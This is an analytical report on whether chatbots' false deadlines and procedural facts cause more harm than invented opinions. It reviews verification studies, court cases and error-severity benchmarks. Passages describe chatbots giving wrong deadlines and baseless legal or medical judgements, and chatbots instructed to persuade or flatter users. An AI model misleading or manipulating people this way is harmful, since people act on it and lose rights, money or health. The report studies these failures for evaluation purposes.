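False deadlines may be a temporary problem if models soon look up every rule, and there is some evidence for this. In ISD's test, answers without citations were much less complete than the rest, and GPT-5.5 did well overall even though many of the rules were difficult. A more careful system could also have solved the Arizona problem by reading both the 2024 law and the statute and checking which one governed the 2026 election. Errors in searching, reading and counting should become rarer as models improve.

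Better models will help less when current rules aren't online, when official pages contradict each other without explanation, or when the user leaves out a fact that decides the case. A careful model can still ask a question or refer the user to the responsible office, but it can't look up the answer. So how much of the problem remains will depend partly on the authorities that publish the rules. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that election officials look for outdated pages and documents on their own sites. Arizona could have reduced the confusion by noting on the statute page that a temporary rule applied until the end of 2026.

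The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Asking a second chatbot can expose an invented date, but models that rely on the same outdated page will repeat its error. An Arizonan who consulted several of ISD's models could have received the same wrong rule from each.

People may trust a wrong date more if it comes with a link to an official site, but ISD and the New York Times study graded answers and didn't observe readers, so neither can confirm this. An experiment could show people the same wrong deadline with and without a citation and record how many rely on it. Whether people open the links also matters, although in the Arizona case opening a link to the statute would only have confirmed the mistake. For an independent check, a voter would have had to contact the county recorder, which decides whether the signature arrived in time.

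## Whether people check before they act

The argument's second premise is that people act on false procedural facts without checking them. This is harder to defend for deadlines because they are easier to check than most claims, such as "your case is weak", which may take a lawyer to assess. One official page usually gives the deadline, and an Arizonan who doubts a chatbot's date can ask the county. So the premise has to be that people don't check even though they could.

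How readers respond to a hallucination matters because graders give the same label to one that a reader notices and one that a reader acts on, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI answers, separates whether readers suspect an error, whether they try to verify the answer, and whether they rely on it. The review also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding, and an Arizonan who opened the outdated statute page would have tried to verify the answer but failed.

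In the formula for harm, $a$ was the chance that a reader acts on a false statement without checking. Readers who check but miss the error lose just as much, so a fuller version includes them:

$$a = (1 - v \times s) \times r$$

Here $v$ is the chance that a reader tries to verify the statement, $s$ is the chance that the attempt exposes the error, and $r$ is the chance that a reader who hasn't found the error acts on the statement.

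Suppose half of all readers check a false deadline, 80% of those checks expose it, and 90% of the remaining readers act on it. Then 54% of all readers act on the deadline ($a = 0.54$). Suppose also that only 10% of readers check a baseless opinion and half of those checks expose it, but only 40% of the remaining readers act on it. Then 38% of all readers act on the opinion ($a = 0.38$). In this made-up example, readers check the deadline five times as often as the opinion but are still more likely to act on it.

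### What people say they check

In a survey for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always check factual content from chatbots, and 51.6% said they always check numbers. A deadline is both, so even by their own account, roughly a third to a half of them might accept a false one without checking it.

Participants often said they had started checking after a chatbot got maths wrong or made up a reference. This is evidence against the idea that figures generally make people less careful. But someone who appeals a ruling only once has little chance to learn from such mistakes.

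Checking also takes some knowledge of the subject. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verification, but they reported less progress in judging whether an output was accurate. One student at first accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar point of tax law.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people most often checked a chatbot's answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, or seeing what other internet users had said, but they did not do so consistently or systematically. Other users' comments are a poor way to check a deadline, because an old forum post can repeat the same outdated rule.

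### What people do

Records of behaviour show much less checking, at least through links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link in the AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

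Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Pew reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March. For deadlines, a bigger problem is that the data cover searches of every kind, and most things people look up aren't worth checking. Someone worried about an appeal might also phone the court, which browsing data would miss. The 1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people verify a deadline.

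People in one small study rarely clicked on references, even though they had been asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates assess answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. Nothing depended on the students' judgments, and the sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much.

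Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) report the most useful experiment in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a web search button below it. Each person saw three correct answers and three wrong ones, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Of the 199 participants, 82 (41%) opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 (32%) opened none, and the remaining 54 did so for some questions. Checking varied almost entirely by person rather than by question, and people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources. One question asked for the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. If precise figures strongly discouraged checking, participants should have checked that answer noticeably less often than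 the others, but they didn't. However, this was only one question, and participants didn't risk losing an appeal if they got it wrong.

Opening more ordinary websites did not make participants noticeably more accurate. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, so $s$ was probably low. It should be higher for a deadline that the responsible office states clearly.

People may check at a different rate in ordinary life, because participants knew they were being tracked and most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension. Participants' descriptions of their checking also didn't match the records. Only 33 wrote that they always checked, although 82 had opened ordinary websites every time, so people can understate their checking as well as exaggerate it.

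### Whether warnings and higher stakes help

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment that tested whether warning people about a chatbot's mistakes makes them more likely to check its output. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks to do using it. Students who had been warned about source summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. On the mathematics problems, the warning had no significant effect, and few students checked. The article gives no sample size or rates, so the size of the difference is unclear.

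Some participants said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit had left them less time to check. Both reasons could apply to deadlines, since looking up a date seems like something a computer gets right, and a person who asks the evening before is short of time. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were more likely to open ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, so they may be less likely to check the answer to "How long do I have to appeal?", which sounds easy. However, a deadline is often easier to check than a complex calculation, because a person may need only to find the right page rather than have real mathematical skill.

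*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) reports another experiment with mathematics. Some high school students read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails before solving puzzles with its help. ChatGPT's suggestions were wrong in half the cases. Students adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and this warning did not reduce their over-reliance either.

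Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed results. In one trial, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, describing where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and made people better at detecting errors in three kinds of task. This suggests that "this deadline may be out of date" would do more than a general reminder, but this would need testing.

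In an experiment at the Wharton business school, also described by Scientific American, cash rewards for correct answers and feedback after each item both made people defer less to faulty AI, but neither stopped them entirely. People with a home or a benefit at stake may therefore check more than participants in a trivia experiment, provided they see a reason to. In *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026), a survey of 432 students, willingness to verify depended on both recognising a risk and feeling able to deal with it, so making an official page easy to find does little for readers who don't suspect a problem.

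Lawyers who cite invented cases show that people don't always check, even when the stakes are high and checking is easy. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had been told that a precedent they cited was made up, promised not to do it again, and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. But lawyers who check their citations don't end up in such stories, so these examples can't show how often lawyers fail to check.

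### Why a precise figure might discourage checking

One possible reason is that people take precision as a sign of knowledge. Someone who says "the 14th" instead of "around the middle of the month" has usually looked up the date. A language model can produce either phrase just as easily, but a reader may apply the same rule of thumb to it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

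So readers take features of the text as signs of knowledge, although the experiments varied length and expressions of uncertainty, not the precision of numbers. If precision matters, it should matter less for "30 days", a round number, than for "14 October". Some of the overestimation may also come from the choice of questions. To cover a wide range of model confidence, Steyvers and colleagues used sets on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

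A second explanation is that readers have no prior belief about the deadline that a false one would contradict. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, most mentioned intuition, such as whether an answer "sounded wrong". An arbitrary deadline rarely sounds wrong, because 20 days is as plausible as 60. To question it, a reader would have to be suspicious of any deadline a chatbot gives, which takes some knowledge of where chatbots fail.

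But a prior belief may offer little protection. In the same experiment, people who said they were familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often. They rated their familiarity after seeing the answer, so a fluent answer may have made the topic feel familiar. Scientific American also describes a simulation of drone warfare in which people classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, then received random feedback from a robot. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed most of the ones the robot disagreed with.

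Finally, a date may make the question feel settled. The reader can put it in a calendar and move on, while a reader told "your case is weak" has reason to ask why. Pew's data fit this idea: people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. But summaries appeared much more often for searches phrased as questions, and people who ask a question may be more likely to stop once they have an answer, whether or not an AI wrote it.

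An experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review provides better evidence. When answers came with explanations, people asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on wrong answers. Adding sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. These results support the idea that an answer can feel complete, but they count against the idea that dates given without explanation are especially dangerous, because people asked fewer questions when answers explained more.

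### Whether opinions meet more resistance

The argument holds only if people act on false deadlines more readily than on invented opinions, or lose more when they do. A large study of British participants, described in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), found that chatbots can sway political views, so readers may not discount a machine's opinion.

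People don't reliably resist misleading arguments from AI, even after a warning. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which participants were shown a misleading article written by AI. The article affected their reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning them about AI beforehand lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the false content reduced it, but only the warning and the correction together removed it entirely.

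These results make it hard to assume that $r$ is low for opinions. They don't show that $r$ is as high for opinions as for deadlines, because a change in somebody's reasoning or political views may not change what they do. For example, a reader who becomes slightly more pessimistic about an appeal could still file it, while one who believes the deadline has passed has no reason to.

Opinions are also harder to check than procedural facts, because readers can't look up whether an appeal is worth the money on an official page. Even if readers trust opinions less, the errors they do accept may therefore go uncorrected for longer.

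### British voters who used chatbots

The strongest evidence against a general worry about misinformed users is the AI Security Institute's study of British voters, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 2,499 adults just after the July 2024 election. Almost a third of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look up political information relevant to their vote. Of these, 87% found the chatbots accurate.

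In the main experiment, 1,147 people researched two political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. They rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research. Research made them believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and both groups improved by almost the same amount. The estimated difference was 0.02 points (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13), which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Chatbot users also finished 6% to 10% faster. In further trials with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing views made no detectable difference.

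The result doesn't show that people checked what the chatbot told them. The chatbot group should have done worse if most people believed whatever a chatbot said and chatbots were often wrong, but a reader who believed 95 true statements and 5 false ones without checking any would still be better informed on average. The topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, which all get far more coverage than a local office's filing rules.

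In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums, and gave others a traditional digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident. So chatbots don't always inflate confidence, at least when their sources are sound.

Neither study covers practical questions about dealing with the state, which make up much of what people ask. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing account for 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations with AI. The topics include taxes, courts and public services, where a wrong date or form can matter more than a wrong belief about climate policy.

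### An experiment on false dates and false opinions

None of the 18 studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues varied the type of content, so none compares false dates with false opinions. Many also record only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they suspected an error or looked anything up.

A direct comparison could have participants earn a real £5 bonus, which they must claim from a mock agency within seven days. On the third day, they ask a chatbot about the claim and see a randomly assigned answer.

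| Group | Chatbot's answer | Agency's website |
|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline | "You have seven days to claim" | Seven days |
| False deadline | "You had two days to claim" | Seven days |
| Baseless opinion | "A claim isn't worth the trouble" | Claims take two minutes and nearly all succeed |

Both bad answers, the false deadline and the opinion, push people towards giving up, and people could find out that either is wrong by reading the same page. The researchers would record who opened that page and who claimed the money. They would ask people about their suspicions only at the end, since asking earlier would prompt them to check. They would need nearly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference if 60% gave up after a false deadline and 50% after an opinion.

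Making both errors equally easy to check isolates the effect of their content, but real deadlines and opinions differ in how easy they are to check. A second version should therefore leave the success rate off the website, as most real offices do. Further groups could test the proposed explanations. One group could be told "a couple of days" instead of "two days", to test the effect of precision. Another could be told beforehand that agencies usually allow a week, so that the false deadline contradicts something they already believe.

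The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards and pay everyone the £5. Such a small stake limits what the experiment can show about a real appeal, because people with much more to lose would probably check more often.

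## What a false deadline costs compared with a false opinion

A mock claim worth £5 can show who gives up after a false answer, but not what people lose when more is at stake. Court records are better evidence of those losses, because people relied on wrong dates and rules from judges and officials long before chatbots existed.

### Wrong rules from judges and officials

Keith Bowles, who was serving 15 years to life in Ohio for murder, lost an appeal after a judge gave him three days too many to file it. A federal court had refused to overturn his conviction in 2003, and he missed the usual 30-day deadline to appeal. He then asked the judge to reopen the period, which the rules allow for people who were not notified of a ruling in time. On 10 February 2004 the judge agreed and gave him 17 days, until 27 February, although the law allows only 14. Bowles filed on 26 February, within the judge's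 deadline but two days after the legal one.

In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Bowles had appealed too late. Justice Thomas reasoned that Congress had set the time limit by statute, so the courts had no power to make an exception, even for someone who had relied on a judge's order. Michael Dorf (2007) pointed out in *The Supreme Court's Most Kafkaesque Decision* that Bowles had lost his one chance to have a federal appeals court correct the errors he alleged.

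Justice Souter, who dissented, called it "intolerable for the judicial system to treat people this way". He explained that the mistake was hard to catch because the 14 days ran from the day the court entered the order in its records, not the day the judge signed it. Bowles's lawyer would have had to call or visit the courthouse to work out the real deadline, and Souter thought the lawyer had probably trusted the date. The other side's lawyers didn't object to the date at the time either.

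Bowles lost a chance to win his appeal, and the value of that chance depends on how strong the appeal was, which the appeals court never considered. The same uncertainty applies to a more extreme case in a footnote by Thomas. Ryan Dickson's petition to the Supreme Court arrived one day late, so the clerk refused it, and the state executed him in April 2007 without any justice having seen the petition. Thomas conceded that one can only speculate whether the Court would have turned it down anyway.

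Charles Richmond's loss is easier to put a figure on. He was a Navy welder who retired because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time while receiving a disability annuity. Under the old rule, he would lose the annuity if he earned at least 80% of his former job's current pay in two successive years. In 1982 Congress cut that to a single year. When Richmond got the chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old rule and gave him an official 1981 form containing it. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, and the government stopped his annuity for six months, which cost him $3,993.

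That figure probably overstates the harm. Richmond earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than his average for the previous four years. The fair comparison is with what he would have done had he known the rule, perhaps stopping work just short of the limit. If the limit was below about $15,900, the wrong advice left him with more cash before tax, though he worked extra hours. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Justice Stevens called the loss "serious but temporary" and noted that the extra earnings had partly made up for it.

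Richmond still lost, because the Supreme Court held that wrong advice from an official can't entitle anyone to money that Congress has not authorised. An administrative board had earlier suggested that he would presumably have learned the new rule if he had asked the Office of Personnel Management instead of the Navy, but that office had itself published the outdated form. Three years later, in *Munns v. Office of Personnel Management* (1993), the Federal Circuit applied the decision to a widow's claim that a misleading official form had made her husband think he could not change an earlier choice. The couple had missed the one-year deadline to change it, and the court could not help her even if her account was true.

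Sometimes the damage can be repaired, but the two repairs described in *Richmond* took an act of Congress and a Supreme Court decision, which few people can get. Justice Kennedy's opinion mentions a law that Congress passed for one person, waiving a deadline the person had missed because a personnel officer misinformed them. Justice Marshall's dissent describes the case of a man named Moser. The State Department had wrongly told him that claiming an exemption from military service would not bar him from becoming a citizen. In 1951 the Supreme Court let him apply for citizenship anyway.

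These decisions support part of the third premise. A false procedural fact can cause a large loss, and a court may be unable to undo it even when the false information came from a judge or the responsible agency. The decisions can't show that this happens often, because cases reach the Supreme Court only when somebody has lost enough to keep appealing. Someone who filed on day 10 after hearing the wrong date from a clerk would not appear in these records.

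### What wrong answers from chatbots have cost

Courts are unlikely to treat people misled by a chatbot better than they treated Bowles. But those people may have a claim against the company that runs the chatbot, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada.

Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the airline offered reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. According to its chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied well within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduced rate because it did not accept applications after travel. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct rule.

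In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt recovered the money, but it took 15 months.

The decision doesn't establish that this was an AI hallucination, though commentators often treat it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 90 days could have come from an old script. The case does show that a customer lost money by relying on a false procedural fact from an automated system.

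Other reported losses concern travel. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes how Mark Pollard missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly told him he didn't need a visa for Chile. NDTV's *Influencer Couple Misses Dream Vacation Flight After Following ChatGPT Advice* reports that a Spanish couple missed their flight to Puerto Rico after ChatGPT told them, correctly, that they didn't need a visa, but left out the online travel authorisation they did need. Both errors were costly and embarrassing, but a traveller can usually book another flight.

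An Australian employment case looks closer to a lost legal right. Branden Deysel resigned from a lift company in October 2022. He had 21 days to bring a claim over the end of his employment, but he filed it 919 days late. He had used ChatGPT to prepare the application, and in *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025) the Fair Work Commission treated his reliance on ChatGPT as a reason against giving him more time.

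ChatGPT did not cause the delay, however. Deysel said he hadn't known his rights and had feared retaliation from his former employer. ChatGPT had told him that the company had broken several laws and had suggested various legal actions, advice for which Deputy President Slevin could see no basis. It had also told him to consult a lawyer or a union, which he didn't do. Its mistake was therefore a bad judgement of the claim's merits, and the main harm was the time the Commission and the company spent on a claim that Slevin called "hopeless".

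Well-documented cases in which someone lost a legal right because an AI system gave a false date are very hard to find, and none of the cases above is one. Yet two tests in 2026 found outdated or wrong information in more than a tenth of answers about voting. The shortage of documented cases could mean that people usually check the answers, that the errors rarely affect the outcome, or that nobody records the cause.

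An English case from August 2026 shows how the cause of a missed deadline could go unrecorded. On 8 August 2025, John Everatt arrived at the pub where he worked, and the landlord told him he was sacked. About two months later, he started searching Google for information about unfair dismissal claims. He still had about a month left of the three-month limit. He first contacted Acas, the conciliation service that people must approach before they sue, on 11 November, four days after the limit had passed.

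In *John Everatt v The Perfect Pint Limited* (2026), Judge Ayre accepted that Everatt hadn't known about the time limit, but found his ignorance unreasonable because time limits are "easily ascertainable through a simple internet search". The tribunal couldn't hear the claim, although it appeared to have merit and the employer hadn't defended it.

The judgment doesn't record what Everatt's searches found. Nothing in it suggests that an AI answer misled him, and he said he had assumed the limit was the same as in other kinds of legal case. But if one of his searches had produced a summary with a wrong date, the judgment might have looked much the same unless he had mentioned it.

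Some people also have a reason not to mention that an AI system caused their mistake. If a court has no power to extend a limit, the cause of the mistake makes no difference, and after *Deysel* a claimant might worry that admitting to using ChatGPT would make things worse.

### When a missed deadline can be repaired

Many deadlines are less strict than the one in *Bowles*. Missing some of them costs only a late fee, and courts and tribunals can often extend others if the person has a good enough reason. The reason for the delay may matter more than its length.

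| Case | How late | Reason for the delay | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Boechler, a US law firm | 1 day | Its lawyer miscalculated the deadline | Refused |
| Bowles | 2 days | A judge gave him the wrong date | Refused |
| Everatt | 66 days | He did not know the limit and had been ill | Refused |
| Hall, an Australian office worker | 75 days | Her union filed in the wrong tribunal | Extended |
| Deysel | 919 days | He did not know his rights and feared retaliation | Refused |

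Alyeesha Hall had 21 days to challenge her dismissal. Her union filed in Western Australia's state tribunal after the HR manager had named a family trust as her employer, which pointed to the state system. Her employer was actually a company, so the claim belonged in the national system. The company did not object until November, long after the national deadline had passed. In *Alyeesha Hall v Matic Transport Pty Ltd* (2026), the Fair Work Commission found her blameless and extended the deadline. The error was about where to file, and it only delayed her by a few months.

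Mondaq's *Four seconds too late* (2026) describes how the same commission refused to accept another claim, also with a 21-day limit, that arrived four seconds after the deadline.

The Boechler case suggests how a court might treat somebody who relied on a chatbot's date. A law firm had 30 days to challenge a tax decision and posted its petition a day late. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could extend this limit, but the firm still had to show that it had been diligent and that extraordinary circumstances had prevented it from filing on time. Shaw (2026), in *8th Circuit denies equitable tolling after law firm's SCOTUS win*, reports that the Eighth Circuit refused the extension in August 2026 because a miscalculated deadline was not enough on its own. The lawyer had calculated the date herself, and there was no evidence that she had checked it with anyone.

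Someone who took a date from a chatbot without checking it would probably face the same objection. So a power to extend time may not help the people this argument is about, who by definition didn't check. It might help those who opened an official page and found the same outdated rule there, since they could show that they had tried to check the date. Even then, an extension wouldn't help a voter once officials have finished counting the ballots.

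The third premise is therefore too strong as stated. A false deadline can cause a large and permanent loss, and relying on one without checking it is a poor excuse for being late. But the evidence consists of individual cases, so it does not show whether such losses are frequent, and in many procedures being late has minor consequences or can be excused.

### Bad judgements that may cost more

The fourth premise, that invented opinions are less likely to cause large losses, is harder to defend. In *Deysel*, a baseless view of a claim's merits mostly wasted other people's time, but a lawsuit in Chicago alleges more serious harm.

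Graciela Dela Torre claimed long-term disability benefits, according to the National Law Review. She and her insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, settled a dispute, and the court dismissed her lawsuit in a way that normally bars a person from suing again. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon (2026) alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged her to try to reopen the case and helped her write the motion, which broke the settlement. It accuses OpenAI of interference with a contract, unlicensed practice of law and abuse of process.

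These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes responsibility. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the suit, arguing that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

If the allegations are true, the harm came mainly from encouragement rather than a wrong date. Some of it fell on the insurer, which never asked the chatbot anything, so an estimate that counts only the reader's losses would leave that part out. The example does mix opinion with procedural fact, because "You should try to reopen the case" is a judgement that implies the court could reopen it.

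Another lawsuit from 2026 alleges that a chatbot's advice delayed care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. This claim is also unproven. But a pulmonary embolism can kill within hours, so a baseless judgement that symptoms can wait could do more damage than almost any missed filing date. Like a deadline, such advice affects when a person acts.

Political opinions can do harm differently, by changing many people's views a little. In the large British study that the University of Oxford described, chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. So an opinion may persuade people partly through false facts, and a grader who labels each answer as either an opinion or a false fact would miss this.

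If ten million voters discussed an election with a chatbot and one in 200 changed sides because of what it told them, that would move 50,000 votes, although hardly any of these voters would feel they had lost anything. In a close election, this could matter more than a few hundred people going to vote on the wrong day.

This comparison is speculative. The experiments measured changes in people's stated views, not votes, and many of the chatbots had instructions to persuade. A chatbot that occasionally invents an opinion wouldn't push everyone in the same direction, so many of the effects could cancel out. False dates can also affect an election as a whole if they reach one side's supporters more than the other's. Still, the persuasion evidence makes it hard to claim that opinions are generally harmless.

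### One appeal and two false answers

Real cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of fact and opinion, but a thought experiment can hold everything else constant. A woman has lost a ruling in a dispute over $50,000. She has 60 days to appeal, it is now day 35, and she asks a chatbot what to do. Her appeal has a 20% chance of winning the full amount and would cost her $5,000 to prepare. On average, it is worth

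$$0.2 \times 50{,}000 - 5{,}000 = 5{,}000$$

dollars to her. In one version of the story, the chatbot invents a limit and tells her that she had 30 days. In the other, it invents a judgement and tells her that her case is hopeless. Either way she believes it, does nothing, and the real deadline passes on day 60. She has lost an appeal worth $5,000 on average, and it makes no difference to her whether the sentence that stopped her was about a rule or about her chances.

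The two losses are equally permanent. She could have recovered from either mistake until the real deadline on day 60. Missing that deadline makes the loss permanent, even if the false answer never mentioned a date.

The two answers also affect her decision in much the same way. Let $p$ be how likely she thinks it is that she is still in time, and $q$ her estimate of the chance of winning if she is. Appealing seems worthwhile to her if

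$$p \times q \times 50{,}000 > 5{,}000$$

which means that $p \times q$ has to be above 10%. Before she asks, she is sure that she is in time and puts her chances at 20%. The false deadline lowers $p$ and the false opinion lowers $q$. She gives up if either falls by more than half, so the chatbot has to convince her that time has probably run out, or that her chance of winning is below 10%.

False deadlines may be more dangerous in this respect. If she is told on day 35 that the limit is 30 days, $p$ falls close to zero, while "your case is rather weak" might lower $q$ only from 20% to 15%, and she would still appeal. But "hopeless" would lower $q$ as far as "too late" lowers $p$. How final a statement sounds may therefore matter more than whether it is a fact or an opinion.

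A false deadline may be easier for her to check than a false opinion. If a friend raises doubts on day 50, she can look up the rule and still file in time, but it may be impossible to find a lawyer to read the file and check the opinion within ten days. However, she may be less likely to question a date than an opinion.

A false answer can even save her money. If the appeal had only a 4% chance of success, it would lose $3,000 on average, so either false answer would spare her that loss if she would otherwise have appealed. If half of those who gave up had a 20% chance and half a 4% chance, the average loss from giving up would be $1,000, not $5,000. People who give up a bad appeal because of a false deadline are unlikely to complain, so the known cases probably exaggerate the average harm.

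A false opinion can also cost her more than the appeal was worth. Suppose the other side offers her $30,000 to settle, and the chatbot tells her she is certain to win. She rejects the offer and continues an appeal worth $5,000 on average. The false opinion costs her $25,000, five times as much as the invented 30-day limit.

### What remains of the distinction

In real life, unlike in the thought experiment, the same sentence can be either a statement of fact or an opinion. An older case discussed in *Richmond* concerned a woman who wanted to return to the United States while pregnant. Her son later said that an American consular official had told her, "I am sorry, Mrs., you cannot [return to the United States] in that condition." No law prevented her from returning. She stayed abroad, and her son did not get the citizenship he would have had if he had been born in the United States.

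The official's statement was a false procedural fact if he meant that the law forbade her to travel, but an opinion about her health, perhaps a reasonable one, if he meant that travelling would be unwise. In 1961, the Supreme Court thought the statement might have been only "well-meant advice" and rejected the son's claim. Either way, the effect on the mother's decision and her son's citizenship could have been the same.

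Whether an error concerns a procedural fact or an opinion is therefore a poor guide to how serious it is. False deadlines deserve special attention because they can settle a person's decision at once and a late filing sometimes can't be fixed. But opinions such as "your case is hopeless" and "those symptoms can wait" can have the same effects, and many false procedural facts do no harm.

The distinction is more useful for testing. A grader can look up a deadline but would probably need a lawyer to assess whether a case is "hopeless", so evaluators can measure false deadlines more cheaply and reliably than bad judgements. That is a good reason to start with deadlines, but their prominence in the results would not mean that they do most of the harm.

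## How existing evaluations grade the seriousness of errors

A chatbot can make fewer errors and still become more dangerous. If an update corrects ten misspelt names but introduces two false appeal deadlines, the error count falls by eight, and a developer who looks only at the count would release the update. The studies of voting answers partly avoided this problem by separating errors that could mislead a voter from the rest. Other evaluators grade or weight each error, but some judge seriousness by how wrong the answer is and others by how much harm it could do.

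*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a way to test whether an existing benchmark misses serious errors. Researchers insert a serious error, such as a made-up medical guideline, into an answer and compare the scores before and after. If the score hardly changes, a good result on that benchmark is weak evidence of safety.

### Grading how wrong an answer is

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded answers from 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions on a nine-level scale from 0 to 4. A correct answer gets 0, and a wrong year for a major event gets 2. An answer whose central claim is wrong, such as the wrong law, gets 3, and an invented statute or book gets 4.

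Two language models graded each answer, and they often disagreed. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.37 for single grades and 0.55 for the average of two. Three human experts who graded a sample of 519 answers agreed more, scoring 0.66 for single grades and 0.85 for the average of three.

To summarise how common very severe errors are, Wang borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes, where small ones far outnumber large ones:

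$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm$$

Here $N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, and $b$ measures how quickly that number falls as $m$ rises. If $b$ is 1, a model makes a tenth as many errors at level 3 or above as at level 2 or above, and if $b$ is 0.5, it makes about a third as many. A low $b$ therefore means a larger share of the errors are severe.

Based on human ratings, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of $b$. Based on the language models' grades, only 31 pairs did. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, the first two models below. The counts below use the language models' grades.

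| Model | Error rate | $b$ | Level 2 or above, per 1,000 answers | Level 3 or above, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.66 | 69 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.12 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.00 | 96 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.05 | 56 | 3.3 |

DeepSeek and Ministral made equally many errors at level 3 or above, and Ministral made more at level 2 or above, even though $b$ makes DeepSeek look much more dangerous. Their slopes aren't really comparable, because in the full results Wang fits DeepSeek's to all errors from level 0.5 up and Ministral's only to errors from level 2.5 up. Llama and Qwen have almost the same $b$, yet Llama made three times as many errors at level 3 or above.

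So models of equal accuracy can differ widely in how many severe errors they make, but a plain count shows this better than $b$ does. Wang also compared the counts directly and found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar accuracy. The counts are probably too high. In a pilot with 100 answers, the language models used as graders gave a grade of 3 or above to every answer that a human expert placed at those levels, but the expert agreed with only 22% of their grades of 3 or above. The graders were also harsher on some models than on others, which could explain part of the differences.

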